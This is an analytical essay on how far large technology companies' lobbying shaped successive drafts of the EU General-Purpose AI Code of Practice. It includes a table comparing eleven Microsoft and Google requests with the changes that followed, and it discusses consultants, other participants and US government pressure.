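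Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments. Any bias would most likely have had an effect through the summaries, because the chairs had little time to read the comments themselves and may have relied on the summaries instead. But the investigators give no example of a slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem.

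In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission should have rejected the contract (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Even if the Ombudsman agreed, that would show a fault in how the Commission chose its contractors, but not that a consultant had changed a provision.

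### Identical wording on discrimination

Google and Microsoft both argued that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should be an optional risk, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports that they used identical wording. Its investigation concludes that the two competitors coordinated their positions on small details of the Code.

The phrase in quotation marks is weak evidence, because it was the chairs' own name for the risk. If whole sentences match, coordination is by far the most likely explanation, perhaps through a trade association that circulated a common text. Neither company's two-page paper in the German lobby register mentions discrimination, so the matching passages must come from other papers. The investigators also report that both companies objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's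 second draft* makes that objection in very similar words, but Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* does not.

If the companies did coordinate, their papers should count as one opinion in any estimate of how widely participants shared a view. But coordination would not explain why the chairs agreed with them. The third draft removed discrimination from the mandatory list, and the companies' request is a plausible cause. The chairs also had a legal reason, since the Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, criticises this strict reading and argues that it made the Code an international outlier. The AI Office had already suggested in December that parts of the risk list might belong in its own guidelines.

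At least three causes are possible, and they may have combined. A chair who already doubted whether discrimination fitted the definition would have found it easier to remove after two of the largest providers asked for its removal.

### Eleven requests and the next text

The table compares 11 specific requests with the next published text. The February requests come from the two short papers by Microsoft and Google, and the next text was the third draft. The April requests come from Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, and the next text was the final Code.

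A request counts as "met" if the chairs removed or changed the duty as the company wanted, "partly met" if they narrowed it but kept some of it, and "refused" if the duty survived, even with different wording. The table leaves out general requests, such as "more flexibility", because almost any edit could count as meeting them. It also leaves out the request on discrimination because the investigators give no date for the papers. That request would otherwise count as partly met, since providers still had to assess discrimination under certain conditions.

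| Sent | Company | Request | What the next text did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Microsoft | Drop the target for engineering hours | Removed it, along with all performance indicators | Met |
| 10 February | Microsoft | Delete the measure on acquired datasets | Reduced it to a question about robots.txt | Partly met |
| 10 February | Microsoft | Delete the measure on lawful access | Replaced it with a ban on bypassing paywalls when crawling | Partly met |
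| 10 February | Microsoft | End routine six-monthly reports | Ended the fixed cycle for re-evaluating models, but kept adequacy assessments | Partly met |
| 17 February | Google | No mandatory third-party risk assessments | Required them for all identified risks, with exemptions | Refused |
| 17 February | Google | Give model size in bands | Added bands, but still asked for the total | Partly met |
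| 17 February | Google | Less detail on energy use | Asked only for consumption | Met |
| 17 February | Google | No copyright duties for training outside the EU | Removed a phrase, but kept the duties | Refused |
| 8 April | Microsoft | Make external assessment optional | Kept it compulsory, with exemptions | Refused |
| 8 April | Microsoft | Make harmful manipulation optional | Kept it mandatory | Refused |
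| 8 April | Microsoft | Drop reports on near-misses | Required no separate reports, but near-misses can trigger an update | Partly met |

The chairs met two requests, partly met five and refused four. They at least partly met six of the companies' eight requests in the third draft and one of three in the final Code. The sample is small, and a different selection of requests could change the proportions, so these figures don't measure the companies' overall success rate.

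The final Code also changed some results. It brought back six-monthly updates, which Microsoft had opposed, for the most capable models, and dropped what was left of the measure on acquired datasets.

The companies sent the February papers to German ministries and members of the Bundestag between three and four weeks before the third draft, but comments to the chairs had closed on 15 January. If a request influenced the third draft, it probably reached the chairs through those comments or a provider workshop. The February papers are much better evidence of what the companies wanted than of how their requests reached the people who wrote the Code.

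The changes to energy disclosure only loosely match what Google requested. The chairs cut the detail that Google objected to, but they also let providers that lack the data say so instead of giving a figure, which Google's short papers had not requested. This exemption caused more trouble than the cuts. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had complained to the Ombudsman that the exemption breached the Act. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. The exemption clearly helps companies, but the chairs may have meant it for those that rent their computers and don't have the data.

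### Other participants who wanted the same thing

It is hardest to infer that a request caused a change when people with different interests asked for the same change. Automated AI research was a separate systemic risk in the first draft but not in the second or third. The Europe Technology Policy Committee of the ACM, a professional society for computing, had asked the chairs to remove it, arguing that faster AI research should not count as a harm to European science. The committee repeated the request in its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025) and complained that the second draft had ignored it, although the chairs had merged this risk into "loss of human oversight". The companies' short papers from February don't mention automated AI research.

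The same committee wanted the Code to cover only the development and release of models, not their use in AI systems. Microsoft made much the same argument in February and April. A reader who knew only what one of them had written might credit that one with any movement in that direction.

By its own count, the committee got eight of its 12 recommendations on the first draft into the second. That is a much better record than the companies have in the table, but nobody suggests that a professional society captured the Code. The committee's success had a lot to do with what it asked for. Several of its recommendations were uncontroversial, such as making clear that the Code covered more than text and image models, and the chairs may have intended to make some of these changes anyway. They may also have already intended to make changes that a company requested, such as a clearer or shorter text.

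There was also lobbying for stricter rules. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, registered a single aim in Germany, which was that the Code should require testing by qualified and independent third parties (*Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes*, 2024). The final Code requires this, with exemptions, although Google and Microsoft fought it harder than any other safety measure. The match between the institute's request and the result does not prove that its lobbying influenced the Code.

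A proper test would compare all the comments on each draft with the changes that followed. In December 2025 a researcher, Mateus Carvalho, asked the Commission for these comments through AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents. In a later message, Carvalho put the number of general feedback forms at about 354 on the first draft, 229 on the second and 158 on the third. Only a handful of company papers are public. If 100 of the 229 forms on the second draft had objected to six-monthly reports, Microsoft's objection would have been one of many. The case for providers' influence would be much stronger if only they had objected.

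### What the chairs and the Commission wanted

The chairs had their own reasons for shortening the text. They described the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as having "a more streamlined structure", and justified several cuts as ways to avoid unnecessary work or to suit companies of different sizes. They dropped the numerical targets mainly because companies could game them, which is a good reason regardless of who proposed the change.

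The drafters' stated reasons are incomplete evidence, because drafters who had given way to pressure would be unlikely to say so, and "proportionality" can describe a sensible simplification or a concession. But the chairs acknowledged that companies had influenced them. The introduction to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists "the expertise and experience of providers" among the things that informed their work. Some of that influence was useful, since only the providers knew, for example, how far training had usually progressed four weeks after they notified the Commission of a new model.

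The Commission was moving in the same direction. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that the Commission had committed to cutting regulation to make Europe more competitive, and counts a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI among the first proposals dropped as a result. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen said she wanted Europe to be one of the leading continents in AI, and Henna Virkkunen promised to implement the Act in an innovation-friendly way. The Commission's AI Office worked with the chairs throughout and had to judge their text, so the chairs had reason to care what the Commission would accept.

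The Commission's concern about competitiveness could also explain the changes, though that concern may itself be partly a result of lobbying. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, an analysis by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power. The figure covers every EU digital law, so it doesn't show how much they spent on the Code, but it does suggest that the Commission didn't form its views on regulation independently of the companies. But Mario Draghi's report and Europe's weak growth also gave the Commission reasons to worry about competitiveness that had little to do with these companies.

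Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* uses a similar method on the Digital Omnibus, comparing the Commission's proposals with the positions of large technology companies and their associations. The comparison can show that the proposals suited the companies, but it has the same difficulty showing that the companies' lobbying caused them. The link may be more direct in this case, because the Commission wrote the proposals itself, whereas independent experts wrote the Code.

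### Whether the US government made the difference

The US Mission's April letter cannot have caused most of the concessions. The chairs made several of them in December 2024, a month before Trump took office, and most of the others by 11 March, several weeks before the letter.

Vance's speech and Trump's tariff memorandum came before the third draft, though the memorandum preceded it by only 18 days. They could have made the Commission more cautious without affecting any particular measure.

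After the letter, the chairs loosened the rules on security and testing, which fits the Mission's request for a less prescriptive text. But they made most of the copyright commitments firmer. Companies had wanted a less prescriptive text since February, so the letter may have reinforced an existing request.

In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a policy brief from the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) write that significant concessions came "particularly in the last few months" of the process. That timing is right for whistleblower protection but fits the copyright concessions poorly, except for the measure on datasets. Their account of secrecy is more persuasive. Experts from the working groups told them that the Commission was open at first but became much less so around the third draft.

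### Influence without a request

Chairs who wanted companies to sign could also have softened a measure before anyone complained about it, and this kind of influence would not appear in lobbying papers. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign. The representative expected the drafters to refuse some demands but concede "enough to get them to sign".

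The final result fits this prediction fairly well. Google signed a text that still required external evaluation. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* quotes Google as saying that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals", though the company still worried about trade secrets, slower approvals and departures from copyright law. Bitkom (2025) likewise found the final Code simpler than the early drafts and closer to the text of the Act. Both still wanted less bureaucracy or a lighter burden, as one would expect from organisations hoping to influence the next version.

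Failed requests are also poor evidence that lobbying had little effect, since a company may ask for more than it expects to get, as Microsoft may have done on external assessment. Public complaints are weak evidence too. CCIA Europe (2024) said the second draft fell short of the first in critical areas, which it called "perplexing", even though the chairs had just given providers much wider exemptions from external evaluation.

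### The measure on acquired datasets

The measure on acquired datasets is the strongest evidence of company influence. The third draft used the "reasonable efforts" standard that Google had requested, and the final Code dropped the measure, as Microsoft had wanted, although rightsholders had wanted it strengthened. No civil society group is known to have opposed this measure, whereas participants on all sides had questioned the one on lawful access.

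Lobbying may not fully explain even the deletion of the dataset measure. In deleting it, the chairs went further than the known industry requests from that spring. Microsoft's April paper no longer mentioned datasets, and the Central and Eastern European industry groups had asked only that providers be free to use a dataset if the supplier didn't answer their questions. The chairs may also have shared the legal doubts about the measure that Martin Ebers had raised on Verfassungsblog.

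But legal doubts alone don't explain the outcome well. The objection to external evaluation was at least as strong, and the chairs kept that measure. They may have considered outside testing essential to safety and worth defending, but seen little reason to risk a dispute with the companies they needed to sign the code over a measure already reduced to a question about robots.txt.
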